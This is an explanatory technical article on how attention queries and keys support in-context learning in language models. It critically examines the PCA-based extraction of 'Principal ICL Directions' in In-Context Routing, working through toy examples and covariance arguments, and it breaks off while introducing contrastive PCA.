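# Shared principal directions in attention queries and keys, and their role in in-context learning

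## What are queries, keys and shared directions?

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. To use the examples, the model has to connect them with the new item it must answer. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, attention makes that connection. It computes a query vector and a key vector for every token (a word or a piece of one), then compares each token's query with the keys of that token and the tokens before it. In *Towards Generalizable Implicit In-Context Learning with Attention Routing*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) made the best-known version of the claim that queries and keys contain a few directions common to many tasks. They claim that principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, can find these directions, and that the directions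 can then be used on tasks that played no part in finding them.

Suppose an ICL prompt contains the lines "The train was late again → bar" and "We laughed all evening → foo", and ends with "The room smelled of damp →". A capable model continues with "bar". Each of the first two lines is a demonstration, and the last sentence is the test input. A prompt with several demonstrations is a few-shot prompt; a zero-shot prompt has only the test input, perhaps with an instruction. The labels here are arbitrary, so a model could not infer "bar" from a zero-shot prompt. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, chose labels of this kind because the model cannot have memorised the mapping during training and must take it from the prompt. Other tasks depend less on the demonstrations. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, give the example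 "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". A model that already associates corn with yellow needs the demonstrations only to establish that the answer should be a colour.

Demonstrations lengthen the prompt, so each answer takes more compute, and reordering or reformatting them can change accuracy. Much of the interest in shared directions comes from the hope of getting few-shot accuracy from a zero-shot prompt.

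### One attention head, step by step

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token), and every layer adds its output to it. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Llama 2 7B, for instance, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each head's queries and keys have 128 dimensions.

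A head multiplies the residual stream $x_i$ of token $i$ by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

It then takes the dot product of the query at token $i$ with the key of each token $j$ up to and including $i$. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the number of dimensions in the head, gives the attention logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive weights that sum to one:

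$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{a_{im}}}.$$

Finally, the head adds up the values with these weights, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_O$. The result is the head output, which goes into the residual stream of token $i$.

In an invented example, a head with only two dimensions attends from the last arrow of the foo/bar prompt. The first coordinate is positive for complaints and negative for pleasant remarks, and the second marks whether a token is a label. The test input is a complaint, so the query at the last arrow is (1, 1). The key for "bar" has a positive first coordinate because "bar" followed a complaint, and the key for "foo" has a negative one because "foo" followed a pleasant remark. To keep the sum short, the only other token is the ordinary word "train".

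| Token | Key | Dot product with (1, 1) | Attention logit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bar | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.73 |
| foo | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| train | (0, −1) | −1 | −0.71 | 0.09 |

If the values are (1, 0) for "bar", (0, 1) for "foo" and (0, 0) for "train", their weighted sum is (0.73, 0.18), which favours "bar". A pleasant test input would give the query (−1, 1), which would swap the weights of the two labels. Swapping the two labels' values instead would also change the answer, but would leave the weights unchanged. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) make the general point that query-key matching determines which tokens a head draws on, while the values and $W_O$ separately determine what it moves.

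The toy head is similar to what Gao and Gao found in three models of three to four billion parameters. In those models, heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the residual stream of the label that follows it. About ninety heads in the upper layers then match the class of the test input against the keys at the label tokens and copy the matching labels. No single head is enough to produce the answer.

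### Directions, subspaces and PCA

A direction is a vector $u$ of length one. The projection of a vector $x$ onto it is the number $u^\top x$, which measures how much of $x$ lies along $u$. In the example, (1, 0) is the complaint direction, and the query (1, 1) has a projection of 1 on it. A direction can also point between the coordinate axes. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few directions. For example, a plane through the origin is a two-dimensional subspace of three-dimensional space. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are $r$ perpendicular directions, the projection of $x$ onto their subspace is the vector $UU^\top x$.

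The dot product splits up neatly along any full set of perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_d$:

$$q^\top k = \sum_{j=1}^{d} (u_j^\top q)(u_j^\top k).$$

A direction contributes to an attention logit only if the query and the key both have a component along it.

PCA looks for the directions along which a collection of vectors varies most. Given $n$ vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\mu$, it computes their covariance matrix and that matrix's eigenvectors:

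$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top, \qquad C u_j = \lambda_j u_j, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$$

The eigenvectors $u_j$ are the principal directions. The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the vectors' projections onto $u_j$, and dividing it by the sum of all eigenvalues gives the share of the variance that $u_j$ explains. The first $r$ directions span the $r$-dimensional subspace that preserves the most variance.

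Suppose the toy head has the queries (2, 1), (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (−2, 1) on four prompts. Their mean is (0, 1). The variance is 2.5 along the first coordinate and 0 along the second, so PCA returns the complaint direction as the source of all the variance. It misses the label coordinate, which is the same in every query but still affects attention. Without the label coordinate, the query (1, 1) becomes (1, 0), the weight on "bar" falls from 0.73 to 0.58, and the weight on the irrelevant "train" rises from 0.09 to 0.28. A shared direction is one that carries variance or causal effect in many tasks. The label coordinate is the better candidate because every classification prompt has labels to find, while the complaint coordinate looks task-specific.

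*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that PCA also forces its directions to be perpendicular, while the features inside a network may overlap or correlate. In benchmarks the review cites, PCA did worse than most alternatives at steering models and detecting concepts. But it is fast and stable and needs no labels, so it is a natural first tool for a large set of queries and keys.

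### Earlier accounts of in-context learning

Researchers had explained ICL in other ways before anyone proposed shared directions in queries and keys. The oldest explanation still relevant here is based on induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head attends to B and makes it more likely as the next token. This requires another head, in an earlier layer, that copies information about each token into the position after it. The induction head uses that information to find the position that followed the earlier A. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that looser versions of this circuit, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, perform most ICL in large models. Their evidence was causal for small models and mainly correlational for large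 ones. They measured ICL by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than by few-shot accuracy.

Hendel and colleagues studied ICL by asking what the model has extracted from the demonstrations. They ran a few-shot prompt with a dummy test input, copied the residual stream at the final arrow in a middle layer, and pasted it over the same position in a zero-shot prompt with a different test input. The model then performed the demonstrated task with around 80 to 90 per cent of its ordinary few-shot accuracy. They called the pasted vector a task vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a task vector acts like a single demonstration blended from all those in the prompt, and confirms the resulting prediction that task vectors fail on certain mappings too complex for one demonstration to convey.

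A function vector is a close relative, built from head outputs. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, select a small set of heads $\mathcal{A}$ that do most to restore correct answers when the demonstrations have shuffled labels. For a task $t$ they average each head's output at the last token over many few-shot prompts and add up the averages:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}.$$

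Adding the function vector for antonyms to the residual stream of a zero-shot prompt makes the model produce opposites. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) later found in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that few-shot accuracy depends more on the heads that compute function vectors than on induction heads.

Li and colleagues contrast their method, In-Context Routing, with these vectors. They argue that a vector added to the residual stream acts only after attention has been computed, stays tied to the task it came from, and cannot control how information flows. In-Context Routing instead extracts what they call Principal ICL Directions from query-key matching and uses them to adjust the attention logits of zero-shot prompts. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest. Since $q = W_Q x$ and $k = W_K x$, anything added to the residual stream in a middle layer changes the queries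 and keys in the layers above it. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers, which fits the idea that they work by triggering later computation. The remaining differences are where each method intervenes and whether one set of directions can serve many tasks, where the older methods need a new vector for each.

### Three claims in the word "reusable"

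Li and colleagues describe "reusable structural directions that emerge during ICL" and a method that internalises ICL patterns. By the time the work appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, its title had changed to *Train Once, Reuse Everywhere*. This wording combines three claims that require different evidence.

One claim is that the same directions account for much of the variance of queries or keys in many different tasks. Running PCA on each task and comparing the results would test this. A second claim is that the model relies on these directions when it learns in context. Removing or altering the component along them in few-shot prompts would show whether the answers get worse. The third claim is that an engineer can push the model along these directions and get better answers on new tasks that weren't used to extract them. Testing this requires measuring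 accuracy on such tasks and comparing the results with pushes along random directions.

An invented example shows how the claims differ. In it, an attention head has three-dimensional queries and keys, and the model does two tasks, classifying reviews by sentiment and headlines by topic. In few-shot prompts for both tasks, the first coordinate of the query at the last token is 6 or −6, depending on the prompt's length. The second coordinate is 1.9 or 2.1, equally often and independently of the first, and the third is always 0. The key is (0, 2, 0) at the demonstrations' label tokens, (0, 0, 2) at the main noun of the test input, and (0, 0, 0) everywhere else.

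The first coordinate has a variance of 36 in both tasks, more than 99.9 per cent of the total, so the variance claim holds for it. But every key has a zero in that coordinate, so it adds nothing to any logit, and multiplying it by a hundred would not change attention.

By contrast, the second coordinate has a variance of only 0.01, so PCA would discard it, but the model uses it to attend to labels. In a prompt of ten tokens, two of them labels, the labels get about 72 per cent of the attention with this coordinate and 20 per cent without it, no more than any other two tokens. Steering along this direction in a zero-shot prompt still fails, because without demonstrations there are no label tokens for the query to match.

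The third coordinate is zero in every query the model produces by itself, so it has no variance and plays no part in ICL. But if an engineer sets it to 2 in a zero-shot prompt of four tokens, the attention weight on the main noun rises from 25 to 77 per cent. If the later layers can work out the answer from that noun, accuracy rises on both old and new tasks.

Real networks show similar gaps. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, a simple linear one and a hard, highly nonlinear one. It generalised perfectly on both, and its last layer read both out in the same way. But in the layer before the output, the simple feature explained over half the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent, so the leading principal components captured very little of the hard one. In the original experiments,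 reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), pushing the representation along the hard feature's direction flipped the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the other. This took a much smaller push than flipping the answer about the simple feature.

A model can also encode information that does not affect its behavior. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a pretrained model in which a linear readout can detect moral framing, although the framing has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

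For steering without use, the cleanest demonstration is a three-number network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). An input $x$ produces the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second number plus the third, which is simply $x$. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second would have one but is always zero. Now take the direction halfway between the first two numbers and replace the state's component along it with the component from a run on another input, $x'$. The hidden state becomes

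$$\left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\ \frac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right),$$

and the output is $2 \cdot \frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'$, exactly as if the edit had replaced the input itself. In normal operation the input reaches the output only through the third number, which this edit leaves untouched. Replacing the whole hidden state with the one from $x'$ also gives the output $x'$, but the second number stays at zero.

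## How are the directions extracted?

The idea for In-Context Routing came from an experiment in which Li and colleagues combined test inputs from one dataset with demonstrations from others. Mixing demonstrations from several datasets gave higher accuracy than either a zero-shot prompt or demonstrations from the best single source on SST-5, where the model grades sentiment on a five-step scale, and on CSQA, a set of five-option commonsense questions. The mixture did worse on CREAK, where the model judges whether a claim is true.

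A larger comparison covers seven target datasets and three models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The mixed prompts beat zero-shot prompts in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, tied in one and lost in four. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on MR, a set of movie reviews, rose from 72.2 per cent with zero-shot prompts to 98.6 per cent with mixed prompts, while Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on CREAK fell from 77.8 to 59.7 per cent.

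Li and colleagues infer that demonstrations from different tasks share a hidden pattern that helps the model, but that the text of demonstrations from other tasks adds noise that can obscure the pattern. They therefore looked for it in the model's queries and keys.

A simpler explanation is that demonstrations from other datasets help when they show the right answer format. MR has the same template and two labels as SST-2, one of the source datasets. Four other targets use letters as answers, as do two of the sources, and SST-5 shares the labels "positive" and "negative" with SST-2. CREAK is the only target with "yes" or "no" answers, which none of the sources use, and it is the only dataset where the mixture hurt all three models. Answer format doesn't explain every result, since Llama 3.1 8B also lost two points on COPA, a causal reasoning test with lettered answers. Choosing from a list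 of options is a pattern that tasks share, but it is much narrower than a general mechanism for learning from examples.

### From prompts to directions

To extract the directions, Li and colleagues built 30,000 few-shot prompts from five datasets, with five demonstrations per class in each prompt. In the table, each answer letter counts as a class.

| Dataset | Task | Prompts | Classes | Demonstrations per prompt |
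|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | Topic of a news item | 10,000 | 4 | 20 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of a movie review | 5,000 | 2 | 10 |
| TREC | Type of answer a question calls for | 5,000 | 6 | 30 |
| CSQA | Commonsense question | 5,000 | 5 | 25 |
| PIQA | Better of two ways to reach a physical goal | 5,000 | 2 | 10 |

AGNews has twice as many prompts as each of the others to balance the three kinds of task, with 10,000 prompts each for topics, sentence classification and reasoning. In all five tasks the model chooses from a short list of answers, so a direction shared across these tasks might not appear in translation or open-ended writing.

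For Llama 2 7B, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Sample a test input and its demonstrations from the training split of one dataset. Write them in that dataset's template, with the test input last and its answer missing.
2. Run the model once on the prompt. At every layer, record the 128-number query and key that each of the 32 heads computes for the last token.
3. Join the 32 queries end to end into one vector of $d = 4096$ numbers, and do the same with the 32 keys.
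4. After all $N = 30{,}000$ prompts, stack the joined vectors of each layer $l$ into a query matrix $\tilde{Q}^l$ and a key matrix $\tilde{K}^l$, both $30{,}000 \times 4096$.
5. Run PCA on each matrix separately and keep the top $r = 8$ directions of each. They form the columns of $U_q^l$ and $U_k^l$, both $4096 \times 8$.

These columns are the Principal ICL Directions (PIDs). For a zero-shot prompt of $T$ tokens, In-Context Routing multiplies the joined queries by $U_q^l$ and the joined keys by $U_k^l$, then uses the two resulting $T \times 8$ matrices to compute its correction to the attention logits.

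The extraction involves no training and does not use the correct answer to the test input. It also treats prompts the same whether the model answers them correctly or not. With few-shot prompts of this design, Llama 2 7B reached 58.0 per cent on CSQA and 59.8 per cent on PIQA, so perhaps two in five of the vectors from those datasets come from prompts where in-context learning failed.

Storing both sets of directions at all $L = 32$ layers takes

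$$2rdL = 2 \times 8 \times 4096 \times 32 = 2{,}097{,}152$$

numbers, or about 4 megabytes at two bytes each. The usual comparison, which Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Implicit In-context Learning*, also make, is with saving the keys and values of the demonstrations so that the model need not process them again. For $M$ demonstration tokens that takes $2MdL$ numbers. Eight directions therefore need as much space as eight demonstration tokens, less than a single news item would fill. In-Context Routing changes attention only in the last third of the layers, so in practice the directions of 11 layers, or 720,896 numbers, are enough. The network that learns how to weight the directions needs some further memory.

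Li and colleagues support using eight directions and five demonstrations per class by comparing accuracies. They report no eigenvalues, so it is unclear how much of the variance the eight directions explain.

### The missing keys of the demonstrations

Li and colleagues chose the last token because the model combines information from the rest of the prompt there. That is a good reason to record its query, which determines which tokens each head attends to just before the model answers, but a poor reason to record its key. Tokens never attend to later ones, so no other token in the prompt uses the last token's key. Later tokens would use it if the model wrote a longer answer, but every answer in these experiments is a single token.

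In the foo/bar prompt, the keys that matter are those at "foo" and "bar", but the extraction would record the key at the final arrow. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context* (2024) describes a real attention head in which keys and queries play the same roles. The key at each label encoded the content of its demonstration, the query at the last position encoded the test input, and the head compared the two. After a demonstration about love, for example, the words closest to the label's key included "kisses" and "goddess". *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) identifies induction heads by how strongly they attend from the final colon to the label tokens.

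Sampling those keys would have taken almost no extra compute, because the 30,000 prompts contain 575,000 demonstrations and the model computes a key for every label in the same runs that produce the last-token vectors. The two kinds of key may share some directions, since each head applies the same matrix $W_K$ to all tokens. The last token may also resemble the tokens just before the earlier labels, because every item in a prompt follows the same template. But PCA on last-token keys alone cannot show whether either is true.

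The omission matters less for steering, since a zero-shot prompt has no demonstration labels to attend to. But the directions come only from the last position, and In-Context Routing projects the keys of all tokens in the zero-shot prompt onto $U_k^l$, including those of the test input. Only experiments can show whether the directions suit those other keys.

### Joining the heads

Each head matches only its own queries and keys, but PCA on the joined vectors finds the directions of largest variance across the whole layer, which favours heads with large vectors. If one head's queries were five times as long as the other heads' but otherwise varied similarly, their variances would be 25 times as large, and all eight query directions could lie within that head's 128 coordinates.

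The logit is a product of the query and key, so a head with long queries and short keys can produce the same attention as one with short queries and long keys. Long queries therefore do not make a head important, even though they would make it dominate $U_q^l$. A head with long keys would likewise dominate $U_k^l$.

The advantage of joining is that PCA can detect a weak pattern spread over many heads. If 20 heads each have a component with a variance of 1, and these components rise and fall together, the joined vectors have a variance of 20 along a single direction. Such patterns are plausible because Gao and Gao found that about ninety heads contribute to matching labels.

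Rescaling every head to the same total variance before joining would keep this advantage and remove the effect of size. Another option is to run PCA on each head separately. This would take the same amount of storage, since eight directions of 128 numbers for each of 32 heads contain as many numbers as eight directions of 4096. But it would require a separate correction for each head, while In-Context Routing computes one per layer and only varies its strength between heads.

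### What the demonstrations add

Li and colleagues want the extraction to capture "systematic shifts induced by the presence of ICDs" (demonstrations). A shift is a difference between two states, but they record only the state with demonstrations.

Jukić and Šnajder (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision*, start from an approximation that splits attention's output into a zero-shot part and a shift due to the demonstrations. The same split for queries shows what is missing. Let $z_i$ be the last-token query for test input $i$ without demonstrations and $s_i$ the change that the demonstrations cause. The recorded query is $q_i = z_i + s_i$, and its covariance is

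$$\mathrm{Cov}(q) = \mathrm{Cov}(z) + \mathrm{Cov}(s) + \mathrm{Cov}(z,s) + \mathrm{Cov}(s,z).$$

PCA finds the directions of greatest variance in the sum $z + s$. If $z$ has a variance of 9 along one coordinate and $s$ has an independent variance of 1 along another, the first principal direction lies along $z$'s coordinate and explains 90 per cent of the variance. This direction would describe differences between test inputs that exist even without demonstrations.

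Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, avoid this problem. They run the model on the same test input and answer with and without demonstrations, and subtract one set of attention outputs from the other. They then fit a linear map for each task and layer to predict this difference using the run without demonstrations. Their method uses attention outputs, but the same paired runs would also give $s_i$ for queries and keys. This would require a second, much shorter run per prompt. A check that needs less compute would be to extract directions from zero-shot prompts and see whether they work as well as the PIDs. Li and colleagues compared the PIDs with random directions but not with zero-shot ones.

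### With or without the mean

If the demonstrations shifted every query by the same vector $s$, whatever the task, standard PCA would miss this completely general effect because it has no variance.

Unlike standard PCA, the formula that Li and colleagues use in their theoretical argument for pooling tasks does not subtract the mean $\mu$. With $C$ as the ordinary covariance matrix, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i q_i^\top = C + \mu\mu^\top.$$

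Their description of the procedure itself just calls for PCA, which normally implies centring (subtracting the mean).

Centring can make a large difference. In the toy head's four queries, the label coordinate was always 1, so PCA with centring did not detect it. Without centring, PCA gives 2.5 for the complaint coordinate and 1 for the label coordinate, so the label coordinate becomes the second direction. If the label coordinate were always 2, it would get 4 and come first.

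Uncentred PCA also has a problem. The mean of the recorded queries is the mean of $z$ plus the mean of $s$, so a direction aligned with this mean may reflect only how the model treats the end of any prompt. Uncentred PCA on the differences $s_i$ would avoid this.

Losing a constant component of the keys is harmless if all the keys in a prompt share it, because it then adds the same amount to every logit of a given query and the softmax cancels it. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) derives a similar result for hidden states, where centring changes every dot product with a given vector by the same constant. But the mean of $\tilde{K}^l$ is an average over the last tokens of different prompts, and other tokens may not share it. If they don't, the component along it still affects attention.

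Some evidence suggests that a constant shift is not the most useful effect of demonstrations. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Woo and colleagues tested a patch that added only the average difference for each task. Its mean accuracy over 12 datasets was 72.8 per cent, slightly below the zero-shot figure of 73.5. A patch with only the input-dependent part reached 80.6 per cent. These patches changed attention outputs, so the result is only indirect evidence about queries.

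### Rotary encoding and grouped keys

All three models that Li and colleagues tested use rotary position encoding. Before taking the dot product, each head rotates pairs of coordinates in its queries and keys by angles proportional to the token's position, so the attention logits depend on the distance between tokens. The angle grows by one radian per token in the fastest pair and by about 0.0001 radians per token in the slowest pair of Llama 2 7B.

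The directions depend a good deal on whether the extraction records vectors before or after this rotation. Suppose the fastest-rotating pair of coordinates in a query is (3, 0) in every prompt before rotation, so its variance is zero. After rotation, prompts of many different lengths spread the pair around a circle of radius 3, with a variance of about 4.5 in each coordinate. PCA would then pick up prompt length. The effect is clearest in the first layer, where the unrotated query depends only on the last token, so length would be the only source of variance among prompts that end in the same token.

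In the 2025 text, Li and colleagues do not specify whether they recorded queries and keys before or after the rotation. Their pseudocode for the training stage takes both directly from $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which suggests unrotated vectors. However, it also uses those vectors to compute the ordinary attention logits, where all three models would apply the rotation, so the pseudocode may just leave out that step for brevity.

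Li and colleagues give $U_q^l$ and $U_k^l$ the same number of rows for every model. That is right for Llama 2 7B, but the other two models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head to save memory. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key heads per layer, so its joined queries have 4096 numbers and its joined keys have 1024.

If $U_k^l$ is a $1024 \times 8$ matrix, the projected keys still form a $T \times 8$ matrix and the correction works as before. Storage falls from $2rdL$, about 2.1 million numbers, to about 1.3 million. The alternative is to copy each key head four times, once for each query head that uses it. PCA then returns the same directions with their entries repeated and halved, and every projection doubles. The learned weights can compensate for this doubling as long as they stay within their allowed range of −1 to 1.

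## When does pooling tasks isolate what they share?

Li and colleagues run PCA on the queries of all five tasks together because they expect pooling to preserve what the tasks have in common and dilute everything else. Whether pooling does this depends on how strong the shared directions are, how many tasks there are and how much weight each task gets.

### The argument for pooling

The argument starts from the spiked covariance model, which the statistician Iain Johnstone introduced in 2001. In this model, noise makes the data vary equally in every direction, and a few directions have extra variance. If the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are sorted by size, most of them are equal and a few "spikes" stand out. Li and colleagues give each task two sets of spikes. For the queries of task $t$,

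$$C_t = S\Lambda S^\top + B_t\Gamma_t B_t^\top + \sigma^2 I.$$

The columns of $S$ are the shared directions, and $\Lambda$ contains the variances along them. The columns of $B_t$ are the directions specific to task $t$, and $\Gamma_t$ contains the variances along those. The noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $d$ dimensions. Keys have the same form.

If task $t$ supplies a fraction $w_t$ of the prompts, the expected covariance of the pool is

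$$S\Lambda S^\top + \sum_t w_t B_t\Gamma_t B_t^\top + \sigma^2 I.$$

When tasks are pooled, the part they share keeps its full size because every task contributes to it, while each task-specific part shrinks to a fraction $w_t$ of its size. Li and colleagues argue that if the task-specific directions are diverse enough, their sum "averages out toward isotropy" and resembles additional noise. The leading principal directions would then be the shared ones.

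PCA sees only a sample, so the argument also needs a limit on the error. Li and colleagues use the Davis-Kahan theorem, which bounds how far a change to a symmetric matrix can rotate its eigenvectors. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a convenient form. If $v_j$ is an eigenvector of the true covariance $\Sigma$ and $\hat v_j$ is its counterpart for the estimate $\hat\Sigma$, the angle $\theta$ between them satisfies

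$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\,\lVert\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\rVert}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\ \lambda_j-\lambda_{j+1})}.$$

The numerator is twice the size of the perturbation, measured by the largest absolute eigenvalue of $\hat\Sigma-\Sigma$. The denominator is the eigengap, the distance from $\lambda_j$ to the nearest other eigenvalue. When two eigenvalues are almost equal, a tiny perturbation can swap or mix their directions.

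Li and colleagues identify two sources of perturbation. Sampling noise shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of prompts, and the leftover task-specific variance shrinks as the number of tasks $D$ grows.

### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose $D$ equally weighted tasks share one direction $s$ with variance $\lambda$. Each task also has one direction of its own, $b_t$, with variance $\gamma$, and all these directions are perpendicular. The pooled covariance is

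$$C = \lambda\, ss^\top + \frac{\gamma}{D}\sum_{t=1}^{D} b_t b_t^\top + \sigma^2 I.$$

Multiplying $C$ by $s$ gives $(\lambda+\sigma^2)s$, and multiplying it by $b_t$ gives $(\gamma/D+\sigma^2)b_t$. These directions are therefore eigenvectors, and the shared one comes first only if

$$\lambda > \frac{\gamma}{D}.$$

The noise raises every eigenvalue by the same amount and drops out. With unequal weights, the shared direction has to beat the largest $w_t\gamma$.

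Now let $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 8$, so that each task varies eight times as much along its own direction as along the shared one. The real weights are one third for AGNews and one sixth for each of the other four datasets. These are the variances in the pool, leaving out the noise:

| Pool | Shared direction | AGNews's own direction | Own direction of each other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks, equal weights | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
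| 20 tasks, equal weights | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 tasks, real weights | 1 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

With twenty tasks, the shared direction ranks first, but with five, all five task-specific directions rank above it. The actual task weights make this problem worse for AGNews, whose own direction is diluted no more than it would be in a pool of three equally weighted tasks.

Pooling works best when the task-specific directions are perpendicular, but some tasks may overlap. CSQA and PIQA, for example, may share a direction for lettered answers that the other three tasks lack. If that direction has variance 8 in both tasks, its variance in the pool is $(\tfrac16+\tfrac16)\times 8 = 2.67$, the same as for AGNews's own direction.

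In-Context Routing keeps the top eight directions, so a shared direction can be useful without ranking first. In the five-task example, it ranks sixth and is kept along with five task-specific directions and two of pure noise. If each task had two strong directions of its own, the shared direction would rank eleventh and PCA would discard it. With twenty tasks, the shared direction would rank first, but the other seven would be arbitrary mixtures of the twenty task-specific directions.

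### More prompts or more tasks

The true eigengap, which is the one that matters in the bound of Yu and colleagues, does not widen as $N$ grows, although Li and colleagues claim that the eigengap widens with both $N$ and $D$. More prompts reduce the sampling noise in the estimated eigenvalues, but they do not change the covariance that PCA estimates. In the five-task example, a million prompts would only produce a more accurate estimate of the wrong leading directions.

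Adding tasks changes the true covariance. Once the shared direction has the largest eigenvalue, the gap to the next eigenvalue is $\lambda-\gamma/D$, which is 0.6 with twenty tasks and cannot exceed 1.

The theorem also gives a weak guarantee when there are few tasks. Here the perturbation is the task-specific part, which has size $\gamma/D$. Without that part, the gap around the shared eigenvalue is $\lambda = 1$, and the theorem bounds the sine of the error angle by $2\gamma/(D\lambda)$. With twenty tasks this bound is 0.8, which allows an error of up to 53 degrees, although the actual error in this example is zero. With five tasks the bound is 3.2 if they are weighted equally and 5.3 with the real weights. Both values exceed 1, the largest possible sine, so they do not limit the error.

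Li and colleagues use the theorem again to argue that the directions remain reliable on new tasks. They model a new task as a small change $\Delta$ to the pooled covariance and bound the resulting rotation by $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ divided by the eigengap. This bound limits how far the directions would move if someone reran PCA on slightly different data. But In-Context Routing keeps the old directions, so their reliability depends on whether the new task has variance along them. A new task's covariance may also be far from the pool's. In the twenty-task example, a new task with variance 8 along its own direction differs from the pool by 8, more than thirteen times the eigengap.

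### Do the premises hold?

Five tasks with a few directions each cannot average out to isotropy in thousands of dimensions. If each task has $k$ directions of its own, the five together have at most $5k$. Filling the 4096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B's joined queries would take at least 820 directions per task, which contradicts the assumption that the task-specific parts are low-dimensional. The argument still works without isotropy if every task-specific spike in the pool is smaller than the shared ones. But that depends on the size of the task-specific variances, and diverse directions alone do not ensure it.

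The model also leaves out differences between the tasks' means. Let $\mu_t$ be the mean query of task $t$ and $\mu$ the mean of the whole pool. With ordinary centring, the pooled covariance is

$$C = \sum_t w_t C_t + \sum_t w_t(\mu_t-\mu)(\mu_t-\mu)^\top.$$

The weighted deviations from $\mu$ add up to zero, so five tasks can create up to four directions in the second sum. These could be strong, because each dataset has its own template and set of answers. For example, AGNews prompts ask for a "Type" and SST-2 prompts ask for a "Sentiment". If the means of five equally weighted tasks lie 3 units from a common point in perpendicular directions, they produce four directions with a variance of $9/5 = 1.8$ each. In the running example, all four would rank above the shared direction. They would take half of the eight places and do little more than identify the dataset.

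Subtracting each task's own mean before pooling would remove these directions at almost no cost. Li and colleagues' pseudocode has no such step.

Another unstated assumption is that the shared and task-specific components are uncorrelated within each task. When they are correlated, pooled PCA can miss the shared direction even without noise, as Yang and Ma (2025) show in *Estimating shared subspace with AJIVE*. Suppose the two components have a correlation of 0.5 in each of the twenty tasks. Their covariance within a task is $0.5\sqrt{1\times 8} = 1.41$, which pooling reduces to 0.07. Because the twenty task-specific directions are perpendicular, these covariances combine to $0.07\times\sqrt{20} = 0.32$, which tilts the first principal direction about 23 degrees away from the shared one. Adding tasks helps, but the combined covariance shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{D}$, while the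 task-specific variances shrink in proportion to $1/D$.

Even if pooling found the shared directions perfectly, they might have little to do with learning from examples. They could encode the prompts' common format, such as the repeated template and the short list of answers, which a model can represent without learning how the inputs map to the labels.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It measures how far a model's behaviour on a prompt departs from a prediction based on average text statistics, and separates the part due to unusual attention. This part was large for in-context learning prompts, but also for control prompts of random tokens, which contain nothing to learn.

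Few-shot prompts with shuffled labels would be a closer control for the Principal ICL Directions. Shuffling preserves the template and the set of labels but destroys the mapping from inputs to labels. Directions that are equally strong in shuffled prompts probably reflect the format or the set of possible labels.

### Contrasting few-shot with zero-shot prompts

Statisticians have several methods for finding structure in multiple datasets that would suit this problem better than plain pooling. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, look for directions with high variance in a target dataset and low variance in a background dataset. If $C_X$ and $C_Y$ are the covariances of the two, their method solves

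$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1}\; v^\top (C_X - \alpha C_Y)\, v.$$

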